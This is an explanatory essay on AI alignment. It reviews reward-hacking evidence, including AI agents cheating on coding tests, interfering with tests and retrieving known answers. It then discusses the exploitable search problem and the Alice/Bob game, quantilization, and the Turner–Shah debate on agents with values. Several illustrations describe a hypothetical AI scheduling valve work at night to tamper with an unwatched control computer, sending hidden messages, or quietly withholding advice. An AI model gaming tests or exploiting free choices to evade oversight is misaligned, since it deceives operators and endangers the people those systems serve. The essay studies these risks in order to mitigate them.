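*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviews the wider evidence, much of it from coding tasks with program tests. In one 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, the AI cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking for methods that the task's designer likely intended raised the rate to 95%. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at a software benchmark and judged that the model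 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful ones.

Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Two of the studies found that they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, while a third found the opposite. Blocking one way to cheat often leads agents to try another. Some models that behave well on standard tasks cheat on harder versions, which is consistent with the train puzzle results.

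These rates are a poor estimate of how often agents would exploit a proof checker. Many of the agents found the answers online or interfered with the tests, and developers can prevent much of that by fixing the theorem in advance and checking the proof in a separate process. But the rates show that developers shouldn't rely on a model not to cheat when they train it on a verdict.

A builder who trains the agent on the verifier's verdicts can, like Helff and colleagues, keep a stricter check out of the reward and watch for a gap between its results and the verdicts. If the builder later adds the stricter check to the reward, a small gap is no longer good evidence that the agent isn't exploiting the verifier, so the builder needs to hold back another check.

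### Twenty choices that the specification leaves open

Even when every passing plan looks acceptable, the AI still chooses among them. *Free parameters* are the choices a specification leaves open among passing plans.

Suppose a waterworks asks an AI to schedule maintenance on 20 valves, and the specification allows the crew to service each valve either by day or at night. The choices are independent, so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 schedules pass. While the crew work at night, nobody else is on site and the control room is empty. An AI could schedule all 20 jobs at night to tamper with the control computer unobserved. An engineer who looked at any one of these jobs would see nothing wrong.

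Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the *exploitable search problem*. They focus on low-stakes tasks, where no single answer does serious damage but an AI can pursue its own aim across many answers. For example, an AI that advises on research might give sound advice each time but consistently fail to mention things the researchers have overlooked. It could also use its choices to send hidden messages.

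Their proposed remedy is a game between two AIs, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice, who doesn't know the test, gives an answer to the task.
3. If the test doesn't label Alice's answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only by producing an answer that scores about as well on the task and isn't evil by the same test.

Bob's test is meant to make Alice unpredictable and need not relate to real harm. In the valve example, Bob's best strategy is to pick one of the 1,048,576 schedules at random and label all the others evil. If Alice favours some schedules, Bob can pick one that Alice rarely chooses. To keep Bob from taking advantage, Alice must choose every schedule equally often, but then wins only about once in a million rounds.

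Suppose the AI needs at least 15 night jobs to carry out its tampering. Only 21,700 of the schedules have that many, so if Alice chooses uniformly, she picks one of them about 2% of the time, while a scheming AI would always pick one. For the general case, Hilton and colleagues assume that each bad answer has a good counterpart that scores about as well, perhaps the same answer with a subtle flaw removed. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's answers are good. That is not enough if a single bad answer could flood a town, which is one reason the proposal is for low-stakes tasks.

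Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that this result falls short of a working method. The argument assumes unlimited computing power, and they don't know how well the game works without it. In the valve example, a perfectly random Alice almost never wins, so real training might get very little signal from the game. Simply rewarding randomness is also flawed, because an AI that writes code can randomize its variable names and still put the same security hole in every program.

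They also considered a trick from computer science. The builder picks a random function that turns each plan into a string of *k* bits, and accepts a plan only if every bit in its string is zero. With 20 bits, about one of the million valve schedules would pass on average, and a computer could find it by trying them all. But a long program may leave thousands of bits open in its comments, spacing and names, and no computer could search through all the possible versions.

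One commenter objected that the game could make a good AI worse. Bob can label harmless answers evil as easily as harmful ones, so an honest AI that always scheduled the jobs by day would lose. To do better, it would have to send the crew out at night about half the time. The authors replied that answers with many dangerous features should be hard to find and usually look bad enough to lose reward. That may be true of sabotaged code, but not of the valves, where a schedule with 20 night jobs is as easy to find as any other and passes just as well.

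For the valves, the waterworks could more simply flip 20 coins and tell the AI the results. This works because the waterworks knows which choices are open and every combination passes. In most tasks, nobody has a list of the open choices.

### Satisficing, random choice and quantilization

Several simpler rules also avoid letting the AI freely choose the top-rated plan. *Satisficing* means accepting any plan that is good enough, such as the first one that passes the verifier, so the AI has no reason to keep searching for a more extreme one. But the first plan it finds depends on where it looks first, and an AI that wants the control room empty can start with the night schedules.

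Choosing at random among the passing plans removes that bias, so the result depends on what most passing plans are like. In the valve example, 98% of passing plans are harmless. But Turner thought that for an agent with wide powers, a random plan that passes a high threshold for diamonds might still tend to involve building a malign superintelligence. This is the earlier problem of short loopholes taking up more of the plan space than honest plans.

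*Quantilization* starts from a distribution of plans that the builder trusts, ranks the plans by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction. Suppose night jobs are cheaper, and human engineers would schedule each of the 20 valve jobs at night 20% of the time, independently of the others. Only about one in 5.5 million of their schedules would have 15 or more night jobs. An AI that minimises cost would schedule all 20 at night, even without any bad intent. A quantilizer that samples from the cheapest 1% of the engineers' schedules would usually pick one with nine or ten night jobs, and would pick one with 15 or more about once in 55,000 times.

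In general, keeping the top fraction *q* of a distribution makes any kind of plan at most 1/*q* times as likely. Here *q* is 1%, so the risk rises at most a hundredfold. The same bound applies to a verifier that filters plans from a trusted source. If one in ten of the engineers' plans passes, filtering makes a harmful plan at most ten times as likely. But if the task is so hard that only one in ten million passes, every accepted plan could be harmful without violating the bound.

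Turner objected that somebody has to choose the trusted distribution and the fraction. If the distribution is uniform over all possible plans, there may be no fraction whose plans mostly lead to real diamonds. The engineers' habits are a reasonable distribution for valve maintenance, but they give almost no weight to plans that no engineer could have written, and such plans are often the reason for using a powerful AI.

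The commenter on *Unexploitable search* preferred a related method, which penalises an AI for departing from what a careful human would do at each step. One of the paper's authors worried that this would limit the AI to human-level performance and require a steady supply of new human examples. Both methods make the AI safer by keeping its behaviour close to what people already do.

### An agent that cares about the outcome

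Turner would rather build an agent that wants diamonds than one that wants a good verdict on its plans for diamonds. In Turner's account, a value is a large collection of learned influences on decisions. Someone who values candy might reach for it on seeing it, plan a trip to buy some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If they didn't salivate, they would still value candy. An evaluator has far less room for error when an agent is trying to get its highest rating.

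Turner also argues that an agent with values uses them to decide what to think about. An AI that wants diamonds can foresee that searching for ways to fool its own judgement would produce fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to search. In the actor-evaluator design, by contrast, the actor tries to trick the evaluator. Turner quotes a comparison of this design to a toaster that contains a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. An AI that cared about safe water would presumably point out the mistake in the six-hour rule, since overflowing the tank would not help it.

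As a first attempt to instill such a value, Turner suggests taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. Turner acknowledges that this leaves open questions, and Shah's reply focuses on them. Shah asks why the mother in the parable would get value-child instead of "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Like the AI that learns to want pictures of diamonds, an AI with a slightly wrong value would pursue it with all its ability and without trying to fool anyone.

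Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, and that an AI with Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after long reflection. Shah had said much the same, but pointed out that this assumes the AI already has Shah's values, which depends on how people built it.

Shah also doubted that an agent with direct values would avoid probing the edge cases of those values. Suppose a diamond-making AI thinks of a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and the question is worth a lot of effort because even a tiny saving adds up across a huge number of factories. Shah thought this looked much like searching for errors in the AI's concept of a diamond. Turner replied, using the distinction from the parable, that such an agent may come across an error but doesn't look for one.

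That distinction is convincing for mistakes that the agent would regret. It doesn't help when the agent's values differ from the designers', because the agent then wouldn't regret the result. If training left an AI caring slightly too much about electricity and slightly too little about floods, the AI would have its own reason to hold back water between the six-hour checks, and a verifier with the six-hour rule would pass its plan.
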